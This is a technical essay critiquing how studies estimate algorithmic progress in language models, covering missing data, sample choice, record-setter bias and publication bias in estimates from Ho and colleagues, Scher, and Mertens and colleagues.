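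Retrieval and distillation became more common towards the end of the period, so leaving them out probably lowers the measured rate of progress. Caches were already in use by 2016, and leaving them out could raise it. These effects are likely to be small in a fit to all models. If a tenth of recent models had an unrecorded tenfold advantage and no early ones did, the average efficiency of recent models would look 26% higher, which adds less than 3% a year over nine years. A study that tracks only the most efficient model at each score is much more sensitive to them, because a single distilled model can set the record.

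It isn't obvious that all five groups should be excluded. A retrieval system that predicts text better for the same training compute seems like a real improvement in methods. The case for excluding distilled models is stronger. As Epoch AI's explainer points out, a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reach a similar capability with less compute, but not to reach a higher capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues don't report refitting their model with any of the five groups included, so we don't know how much the exclusions affect their results.

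### Missing parameter counts and training details

Some papers do not report how many parameters their models have. If such a model follows a well-known earlier design, Ho and colleagues use the earlier model's count. Otherwise they look for the count in other papers or, for some recurrent networks, calculate it from the number and size of the layers.

Such estimates contain errors, and even random errors bias the result. They weaken the apparent relationship between size and loss, which makes the exponent too small. Because calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by the exponent, the rate comes out too high. Suppose the recorded parameter counts are typically off by a factor of 2, while the true counts of models from the same date typically vary by a factor of 10. In a simple regression, the exponent would be about 8% too small, and the growth in parameter efficiency would be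 at least 9% too high. A bias of this size is tolerable, but it grows quickly with the size of the errors.

Details about training are missing more often. For D, the main fit uses the size of the training dataset, including any text used for fine-tuning. An alternative is the number of tokens the model processed in training, which also depends on the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset. When a paper doesn't state the epochs, Ho and colleagues try to work them out:

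epochs = context length × batch size × training steps / tokens in the dataset

Even so, the number of epochs remained unknown for around 90 models in the preprint and 100 in the published version, about 40% of the sample. The team tried both dropping these models and assuming one epoch for each. The table shows the median doubling times in months, with 95% intervals. In the rows with diminishing returns, repeated text counts for less.

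| Measure of training data | Unknown epochs | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | not needed | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens processed | dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens processed | assumed to be 1 | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| With diminishing returns | dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| With diminishing returns | assumed to be 1 | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

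In the preprint's fit to tokens processed, the treatment of missing epochs changes the yearly factor from 11 to 2.5. Both treatments have problems. Dropping models with missing epochs discards much of the sample, and papers that report epochs may differ from papers that don't. Assuming one epoch is clearly wrong for some models, since some papers report between 100 and 1,000.

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues concluded that their results were robust to the choice of measure. In the published version, they are more cautious and suspect that assuming one epoch is a poor choice. They also give good reason to distrust the count of tokens processed, since repeating text helps much less after about four epochs.

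Using dataset size avoids most of the gaps, but it tracks compute less closely. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives training compute only if D counts every token processed, including repeats. A model trained for 50 epochs on Penn Treebank used about 50 times as much compute as its dataset size implies. If early models typically trained for 50 epochs and recent ones for one, the main fit would miss a reduction in compute of up to 50-fold, or a factor of 1.5 a year over nine years. This may partly explain why the fits to tokens processed tend to show faster progress when the team drops models with unknown epochs.

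### Why information is missing

Missing information does little harm if it is unrelated to how good a model's methods are. If some authors forgot to state the batch size, the sample shrinks and the interval widens, but the estimate isn't biased. Gaps that depend on a model's date or size are also fairly harmless, provided the equation has the right form, because it already includes both.

The shortage of early models mainly makes the estimates less precise. Ho and colleagues describe their data as relatively sparse before 2017. Their sample starts in 2012, but the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. Models without a compute estimate can still be included in the fit because the equation uses only parameters and data. In a straight-line fit, a model's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date, so errors in a handful of models from 2012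 to 2014 can noticeably change the result.

Missing information is a more serious problem when it depends on who built the model. The equation used by Ho and colleagues assumes that everyone's methods are equally good at any given date. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that no company had better methods than another, or than academic researchers, in the same year. Whitfill adds a term ε to the equation for how far a model's methods are ahead of or behind the trend. Across all models, ε averages zero and is unrelated to date.

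That may no longer hold among the models in a dataset. After 2020, several leading developers stopped publishing basic facts about their models. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4 or its training data, and Ho and colleagues had to rely on an outside report for the number of epochs GPT-4 was trained for. If these developers also have the best methods, the average ε of the models remaining in the dataset falls after 2020, and the fit gives too low a rate of progress.

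Suppose a quarter of all models come from developers whose methods are 4 times as efficient as everyone else's, and these developers stop publishing partway through the period. The average efficiency of the later models in the data then falls by a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.4. If the true rate of progress is 3.0 times a year, this would lower the estimate to about 2.9 over nine years, but to 2.5 between two groups of models released two years apart. The missing models therefore bias estimates much less over longer periods.

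This is a bigger concern for recent estimates based on task scores, which cover only a few years and many closed models. Anyone can test a closed model through its public interface, so its score is usually available, but its training compute is often unknown, according to Epoch AI's explainer. Outside estimates can fill the gap, but if they are consistently too high or too low for one company, the error will look like a difference in that company's methods. Even less information is public about post-training compute, too little to establish a growth trend.

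Researchers can check how much the missing models matter by recording what kind of organisation built each model and adding a term for it to the equation. This would prevent a shift from company to academic models being mistaken for a change in the rate of progress, though it can't recover the missing models. Another check is to add made-up entries for the missing models, assume they are 2, 4 or 10 times as efficient as the rest, and see how much the estimate changes.

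### Several models from one paper

Models from the same paper usually share code, training data and test settings. If one of them scores better than the equation predicts, the others probably do too, so they provide less evidence than the same number of models from different papers. Treating them as independent in the fit will make the interval too narrow.

The size of the problem depends on how correlated the errors of models from the same paper are. Ho and colleagues estimate this correlation at about 0.45. For estimating the effect of a variable that all models in a paper share, such as publication date, m models with correlation ρ give about as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.45, three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent models, and the 14 OPT models to about 2. The correlation is therefore strong enough to make most of a large family redundant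 for estimating a trend over time, although Ho and colleagues call it "not very strong". Even if every paper contributed only three models, an interval that ignored the correlation would be about 28% too narrow.

Ho and colleagues also ran a fit that drops the limit of three and includes all of a paper's models. To account for the correlation between those models, it assumes that errors have correlation ρ within a paper and zero between papers, and it estimates ρ together with the other constants by maximum likelihood. In the preprint, this fit gave a doubling time of 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8, compared with 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) in the main fit. The medians are almost the same, but the fast end of the interval rises from 6-fold progress a year to 18-fold.

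In the published version, the correlated fit gives 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9, against 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) in the main fit. Ho and colleagues describe this as consistent with their core estimates. The intervals overlap, but the estimates are not close. The central rate rises from 3.9 to 6.3 times a year, and the fast end of the interval rises from 12 to 256. The correlated fit also adds the models that the limit removed, so the comparison changes two things at once.

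The ends of all these intervals are rough because the team calculated them from 100 refits on resampled data. Each end of a 95% interval therefore depends on the two or three most extreme refits on that side. More refits would take little compute and make the ends more stable.

### The refit without transformers

The transformer was such a large improvement that Ho and colleagues also tried to measure progress without it, by refitting the equation to the 127 models that don't use it. In the preprint, this gave a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. In the published version, they report only a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months and call the estimates extremely noisy.

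A negative doubling time means that efficiency falls over time. A doubling time of −11.7 months means that the compute needed for a given score doubles every 11.7 months.

The doubling-time interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months shows that the fit failed, not that progress without transformers was close to zero. Zero progress corresponds to an infinitely long doubling time, which lies outside the interval. The interval includes doubling times near zero, which mean that efficiency is rising or falling extremely fast. If its ends are percentiles of the doubling times from the refits, as elsewhere in the paper, only about 5% of the refits gave progress slower than 2.8 times a year, the rate at a doubling time of 8.0 months. The rest gave faster progress or a decline.

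The smaller sample is one cause, since the equation has ten constants to estimate. Another is probably the difficulty of estimating the exponent b, which is especially hard to do from models trained on the benchmark's own training set. Most of the non-transformers were trained that way. The refit therefore can't show whether progress was steady or came largely from the switch to transformers.

To avoid this confusion, researchers should report the yearly growth rate g and its interval whenever zero progress is possible. As progress turns negative, the growth rate passes smoothly through zero, while the doubling time jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. Readers can't convert the published doubling-time interval to growth rates, because the refits fall in a different order on the two scales.

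### The coding error and the corrected data

In a note to Epoch AI's explainer, Anson Ho reports that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, but that it "didn't change the numbers very much". Ho doesn't describe the bug or give the figures before and after the fix, and Whitfill's paper on the study doesn't mention it. Even a small change could matter for long extrapolations, since raising the yearly rate from 3.0 to 3.5 times, a tiny shift compared with the reported interval, would multiply the total gain over nine years by 4. The study's code is in Epoch AI's public repository, lm-algorithmic-progress, where other researchers can check the calculation.

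The team's data corrections before the NeurIPS version had a clearer effect. That version also changed how it pools different equations, but the preferred model involves no pooling, so it better isolates the effect of the corrections. Its central rate rose from 2.7 to 3.9 times a year, and its interval widened, mainly at the fast end. The change is well within the original uncertainty, as Ho and colleagues note, but it is larger than the effect of several of their robustness checks, such as adding vocabulary size or an irreducible loss.

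Epoch AI's explainer gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which Ho attributes to updated data. This probably reflects the same round of corrections, because the limits match those in the published abstract. Doubling every 22 months is 1.5 times a year, and doubling every 2 months is 64 times a year.

### What to record for each model

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the dataset keeps the information needed to undo each choice. For every model, a new dataset should record:

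- the paper it comes from and the kind of organisation that built it
- the release date
- the number of parameters, and whether the developer reported it or someone else estimated it
- the size of the training dataset and the number of epochs, in separate columns, with unknown values left blank
- the training compute, how it was estimated and how large the error could be
- any compute spent on a larger teacher model, an architecture search or synthetic data
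- the architecture, and whether the training data included the benchmark's training or test set
- every published score, with its test text, unit and settings
- the reason for any exclusion, as a label on an entry that stays in the dataset
- the date and content of each correction

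## Frontier models only, or every model

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, puts algorithmic progress at 3 to 60 times a year. The low estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted an equation to every model that met their criteria, while the high estimate comes from an analysis of the cheapest models to reach each score. The two studies also used different tests and periods, but the choice of models can change an estimate several-fold even when those stay the same.

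This matters to people who use the estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. In its simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty in the results than all the other inputs combined.

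### Four samples

| Sample | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All published models | How much has typical practice improved? | The mix of developers changes |
| Notable models | How much have influential models improved? | Cheap models get in only if they do well |
| Most capable models at each date | How much do better methods add at the top? | Few models, and their compute rises with time |
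| Efficiency record-setters | How cheaply can a developer match a known level? | A few unusual models determine the trend |

A model sets an efficiency record when it reaches a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. A developer can set a capability record without an efficient model by using ordinary methods to train the largest model yet. That model then becomes the baseline for measuring efficiency at its new score, so later models that reach the score will look efficient by comparison.

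"Notable" usually means that a model meets Epoch AI's criteria, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or special historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than both $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. A little over half of the models in the Rosetta Stone dataset are notable.

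These criteria can bias an estimate of progress. A model that was expensive to train can qualify on cost alone, while a cheap one has to be unusually good or popular. The cheap models in the sample are therefore better than cheap models in general, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is and progress look faster than it is.

### The same data under different samples

The Rosetta Stone paper tracks the quality of methods (capability minus the expected benefit of compute) in two samples: the models that were most capable at each date and those that had the best methods. The second sample resembles the efficiency record-setters, except that it has a single record for all capability levels.

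The table shows the yearly efficiency factors with 95% intervals. The rows differ in which models the team used to estimate the benefit of compute (the slope k) and in whether the data included distilled models.

| Models used for the slope | Distilled models | Most capable models | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with known compute | not specified | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.8) |
| LLaMA | excluded | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
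| LLaMA | included | 5 (3 to 10) | 9 (5 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | excluded | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 2 | included | 3 (2 to 7) | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | excluded | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | included | 20 (8 to 40) | 30 (20 to 40) |
| Qwen 2.5 | included | 8 (4 to 20) | 10 (9 to 20) |

Choosing the models with the best methods raises the estimate by a factor of up to 1.8, but the choice of slope matters much more.

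Most of the intervals are narrower for the models with the best methods, partly because a series of records can't fall. Its points lie close to a rising line even when the underlying data are noisy, so the interval of 2.6 to 4.8 probably understates the uncertainty.

Including distilled models makes little difference. The team's central estimate for the most capable models drops from about 6 to about 5, and even that drop may be due to rounding, because the averages in the paper (a slope of 0.1625 and a gain of 0.3 units a year) work out to about 6. Distilled models are usually smaller versions of frontier models, so they rarely set capability records. The split between distilled and other models is also unreliable, since the team thinks that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

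The results are much less stable when the team looks only at record-setting models within a narrow band of capability. For models scoring between 1.3 and 1.6 on the capability scale, the compute needed fell 300-fold a year. Moving the band up by 0.1, to between 1.4 and 1.7, reduces the estimate to 10-fold a year.

The team also ran the reverse analysis, estimating how much the best capability rose each year among models with roughly equal compute. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At the team's average slope of 0.168, a gain of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11 times as much compute, close to the median of 10 from the capability bands. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods use the same models and measure progress by the record-setting ones.

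### Scher's estimate from record-setters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Aaron Scher's estimate of 60 times a year in December 2025. Scher wanted to measure what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. He distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, where developers are trying to reach capabilities that no model has yet. Catch-up can be faster because developers can learn from the outputs of existing models and already know that the goal is achievable.

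Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For thresholds set every five points on the index, he found the first model to reach the threshold and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and used its slope to estimate how much the compute needed to reach the threshold fell each year.

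The last column below shows the lowest and highest results when Scher removed one record-setter at a time and worked out the records again.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Record-setters | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16 times | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70 times | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11 times | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9 times | 8 to 33 |
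| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210 times | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17 times | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26 times | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16 times | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000 times | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 times | – |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11 times | – |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6 times | – |

The median is 16 times a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average on the logarithmic scale, with subjective weights that were zero for thresholds of 50 and above, and got 57, which he rounds to 60. The median and the average differ almost entirely because of two thresholds. Removing the 45 threshold lowers the average to 25 times a year, and also removing the 25 threshold lowers it to 17. The median therefore seems to be the better summary.

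The figure of 30,000 arose because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much less estimated compute. Scher acknowledges that the field's methods did not improve tenfold that week. The data for this threshold also cover less than seven months, so the slope depends heavily on when a few models were released. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho treats the result as an obvious outlier and prefers the median, but says such cases somewhat undermine his trust in the approach.

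Scher concludes from the removals that unusual models are not the main cause of the fast rates. At every threshold up to 45 except one, the compute needed still fell by a factor of about 8 or more a year whichever model he removed. This is good evidence against a factor as low as 3 a year for catch-up on this index. It is weaker evidence on whether the true figure is 10 or 60, partly because the thresholds aren't independent. A model that scores 50 also passes every lower threshold, and the last record at each threshold from 30 to 50 has the same date, so a single release probably sets the endpoint of all five trend lines.

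Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the results, because a model whose compute is listed as far too low will wrongly appear to set a record. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year, before Scher corrected the figures for a couple of models. When he kept only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident", the weighted average fell to 47× a year and the median to 13×.

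As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series released about 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to about a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer one is a reasoning model and produced about seven times as many tokens on the index, so some of the reduction in training compute came from using more compute for each answer.

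### The critics

In the published discussion of the analysis, one critic argued that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The critic said their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. These models are easier to catch up with than GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a single rate for both groups doesn't accurately describe either one.

When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the fall in the average was large for what was probably the effect of a single model.

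The broader point about starting models still holds. Scher agreed that the data lack many closed models because their compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1, for instance, would have reached Grok 3's level first, and plausibly with less compute. Starting from o1 would have made the later fall in compute smaller.

The critic also objected that the estimates vary too widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, which brought in Grok 4, the yearly fall at the 50 threshold became a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number, only the conclusion that catch-up is much faster than 3 times a year. The critic agreed with that conclusion.

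Another objection was that some of the index's scores for older models are estimates of unknown origin, which makes the early part of each trend less reliable. Scher found similar results when he used only models from July 2024 onwards, with a median of about 17 and a weighted average of about 70. He had a weaker answer to the objection that recent developers optimise for recent benchmarks. The index gives a lot of weight to tasks such as using software tools, which almost nobody trained models for in 2023, so it probably understates what older models could have done if the same compute had been used to train them with a different focus.

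DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and gave an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic predicted a 13-fold fall, to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. They disagreed less about the trend than about what it measures, since the critic expected the index to overstate real catch-up.

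### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much broader sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a public leaderboard for open models. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β·log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + ε

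Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The period effect measures improvement across the field in three periods of nine to twelve months each. The developer effect measures how much better or worse a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute. Including it keeps a change in the mix of companies from being counted as progress. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

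Dividing a period effect by β converts it into compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods. With β = 0.79, this increase is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly factor is about 3.5.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to subsets of the data. Converting their coefficients in the same way gives very different rates:

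| Sample | Models | Gain in log-odds from 10 times the compute | Efficiency gain, first to last period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 times | 3.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 times | 1.6 |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 times | 1.4 |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51 times | 11 |

The rates of 1.6 and 1.4 are not significantly different from no progress. Most of the high rate for larger models comes from the low estimate of how much compute helps. With the slope for all major developers, 0.89, the same period effect would be equivalent to only 8 times the compute, or 3.6 times a year. Splitting a sample by compute narrows the range used to estimate the slope, which makes the result less reliable.

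The progress behind the full-sample figure of 3.5 was also uneven. The period effect was 0.70 in the middle period and 0.69 in the last, so all the measured progress came between the first two periods. The whole field seems unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024. One possible explanation is that the leaderboard filled up with minor variants of existing models. The 770 leaderboard models whose training data the team could trace to a base model came from only 211 base models, so the sample contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

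### How much of the frontier's progress comes from compute

Mertens and colleagues found that compute matters most for the best models. It explains 32% of the variation in performance across the full sample, but for the best model in each period, they attribute 77% of performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last, which they summarise as 80 to 90%. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while the part of GPT-4.5's performance not explained by these factors subtracted 1.3.

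This result depends on compute figures that look doubtful. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP by 2025. At the report's growth rate of 5 times a year, frontier compute would have grown about 14-fold in 1.6 years. Part of the discrepancy comes from using Llama 2 70B as the starting point. GPT-4 was much stronger and came out in March 2023, within the first period, so it is presumably missing from the data or listed under a later date.

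Mertens and colleagues checked their findings by removing the models for which they had relied on an outside website's estimates. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the top model, scoring 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B. (Their table gives 2.5, apparently carried over from the main analysis.) Compute contributes 1.5, which seems to confirm that it dominates.

However, the study lists DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so its actual training compute was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18 times less. With that figure, compute contributes only about 0.5 of the 1.8, and better methods account for most of the improvement. The claim that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance is therefore uncertain, although compute has clearly been a large part of frontier progress.

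The study also leaves out ten reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use to answer questions. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress looks less dependent on scale when they are included. Leaving them out affects the end of the period most, since the models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index from September 2024 onward were reasoning models.

Below the frontier, efficiency gains are much larger. Google's Flan-UL2 reached a corrected score of 15% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold. Even if spread over the full 2.2 years from January 2023 to the end of the data, these reductions are about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The period effects account for only a 7.5-fold reduction in either case. The rest comes from advantages of particular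 developers and models, or from compute that the totals omit. Minitron 4B is a pruned and distilled version of a larger Nvidia model, and 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens.

### Why records improve without better methods

The best of many attempts tends to beat the best of a few, and a simple calculation shows how much this can affect efficiency records.

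Suppose that methods don't improve at all, but that some models turn out more efficient than others. Their efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 3. The best of 10 models is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. If the number of models released each year grows from 10 to 100, the typical efficiency of the year's best model therefore rises by

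3^(2.51 − 1.54) = 3^0.97 ≈ 2.9

times. Over nine years, this would add about 12% a year to the measured rate. Over two years, it would add 70% a year.

An all-time record rises even if the number of releases per year stays the same. With 10 models a year, the record after two years is the best of 20, which is on average 1.4 times as efficient as the best of the first 10. The third year raises the record by another factor of 1.2. This effect shrinks as the series gets longer, so it distorts short series most.

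A factor of 3 is not an extreme assumption. After accounting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that models from major developers at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a log scale, the standard deviation is about a factor of 4.3, and growth from 10 to 100 models would raise the efficiency of the best model by a factor of about 4.1. Some of the spread comes from errors in scores and compute, or from models that specialise in other tasks.

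The calculation assumes that models are independent, which exaggerates the effect when many share the same base model or training data. Measured selection effects can be smaller than simple formulas suggest. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) tested this in AutoML, where software automatically tries out many machine-learning models. Picking the candidate with the best test score, instead of choosing on separate data, inflated accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at the largest budget, compared with an upper bound of 1.30 points from a standard formula. The inflation grew with the number of candidates.

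Whether this is a bias depends on the question. If the spread in efficiency is real, the record-setting model did reach the score with that little compute. That matters to someone worried about cheap copies of a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that a typical developer's methods have improved. If the spread comes from errors in the compute estimates, the record is misleading for both purposes.

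Tracking a high percentile instead of the record reduces the problem, because the expected maximum rises with the number of models while the 98th percentile of the underlying distribution does not. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to fit the 98th percentile of test scores as a function of pre-training compute. They chose it over the raw maximum because outliers were common in every model family. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted curve gives a score of 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

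Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models from the next period stayed below the curve. On four of six tests, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, but on mathematics newer models kept exceeding the curve. The stability on the four tests doesn't rule out steady progress, because the later periods are only three months long, and efficiency that triples every year grows by about a third in that time. A two-point error also means that up to twice as many models as intended could have exceeded the curve.

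Estimates of growth in parameter efficiency also differ between record-setting models and full samples. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tracked only the open models with the most capability per parameter, and found that this maximum doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about 12-fold growth a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fitted the scores of 100 open models on a test of factual recall as a function of size and date. The coefficients imply that parameter efficiency grew about 1.3-fold a year, which was not significantly different from no growth. The choice of sample may not explain the whole gap, because reasoning skills may be easier to compress into fewer parameters than facts. Neither figure measures compute efficiency, since developers can make up for fewer parameters by training on more data.

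### Why frontier models alone are not enough

Restricting the sample to the most capable models excludes minor variants but leaves few data points. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models contains only four releases from September 2024 to mid-April 2025: o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Their scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide, or more than four months of progress at the later trend of 14 points a year.

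A more basic problem is that compute at the frontier rises almost in step with time, so frontier data alone can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. If compute grew by exactly 5 times a year, the Rosetta Stone trend of 0.55 units a year would be equally consistent with methods improving 20-fold a year (k = 0.12), 1.8-fold (k = 0.25) or not at all (k = 0.34).

Real compute growth isn't perfectly regular, so a regression can produce an answer, but its uncertainty grows quickly as the correlation between date and log compute rises. A correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of the time trend about 3 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated data, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7 times as large. A sample with small and large models from the same date avoids most of this problem. It is therefore often better to estimate the benefit of compute from a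 broad sample or model families, and to use frontier models only for the trend in methods. This assumes that extra compute helps as much at the frontier as it does for smaller models.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 explainer, Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The effects of better methods and more compute are easier to separate in a sample of frontier models from such a period than in one from more typical years, when both rose together, as long as the compute figures include post-training.

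## Publication bias toward successful models

Research teams train many more models than they publish, and they mostly publish the good ones. This publication bias makes published methods look better than typical ones. It can also distort the estimated rate of progress, depending on how the selection varies with date and model size.

No published study appears to have measured publication bias in a dataset used to estimate algorithmic progress in language models. Ho and colleagues don't list it among their study's limitations. Indirect evidence comes from experiments that retrain older methods and from fields where researchers have measured the bias.

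### From training run to dataset

Published models are more efficient than typical ones because successful results are more likely to be reported and published. Teams often don't write up a new design that performs worse than the standard one. When a design performs better, the team has usually trained it with many different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model) and reports only the best result. Reviewers then favour papers that set a new record. The people who compile a dataset can strengthen the effect, as Ho and colleagues do by giving priority to the lowest perplexities in papers with many models.

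Secrecy works in the opposite direction, because it keeps some of the best methods out of the published record.

Teams also tend to tune rival methods less than their own. This exaggerates the gain a paper claims for its new method, but not necessarily the progress estimated from a dataset of models. A poorly tuned rival included in the dataset counts as an inefficient model with a recent date, which makes progress look slower.

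### When a filter changes the trend

Suppose that methods become twice as efficient every year, and that published models are more efficient than typical ones by some factor. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Year | All models | Published, constant filter (4 times) | Published, tightening filter (1 to 8 times) | Published, loosening filter (8 to 1 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
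| 2018 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 2020 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| 2022 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 64 |
| Yearly factor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The constant publication filter makes every year's models look four times better, but it doesn't change the estimated rate of progress. The estimate is biased only if the filter changes over time and, as with drift in test settings, the bias is smaller over a longer period.

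It isn't clear whether publication bias toward successful language models has grown or shrunk. Stiffer competition for conference places and larger tuning budgets would increase it, while public model collections, where anyone can upload a mediocre model, would reduce it. In science generally, publication bias does seem to change over time. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis of over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the share reporting positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

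Even if a filter doesn't get stricter over time, it can distort the estimated rate of progress if it is stricter for small models than for large ones. This seems plausible, because a small model usually needs a good score to be published, whereas a very large model attracts interest because of its size. In the next invented example, ten times the compute truly adds 10 points to a test score, and two years of better methods add 6 points. The filter raises the average score of the smallest published models by 8 points, the middle ones by 4 and the largest by none.

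| Average score | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 2018 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| All models, 2020 | 46 | 56 | 66 |
| Published models, 2018 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| Published models, 2020 | 54 | 60 | 66 |

Among all models, ten times the compute adds 10 points, so the 6 points gained in two years are equivalent to 10^(6/10), or about 4 times the compute, which is a factor of 2.0 a year. Among published models, ten times the compute appears to add only 6 points, so the same gain looks like a tenfold saving in compute, or 3.2 times a year. The filter raises the estimated rate from 2.0 to 3.2, even though it didn't change between 2018 and 2020, because it makes compute look less useful.

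The distortion is worse if the standard for publication rises with the size of typical models. Suppose that by 2020 a model with 10²⁰ FLOP has to be as exceptional as one with 10¹⁹ FLOP had to be in 2018. Published scores in 2020 would be 58, 64 and 70. The gain over two years would be 10 points, and the measured rate a factor of 6.8 per year.

Ho and colleagues' fitted exponents are much lower than those from controlled experiments. Publication bias toward successful models would produce low exponents, but so would other problems with the data, so the gap is weak evidence of that bias.

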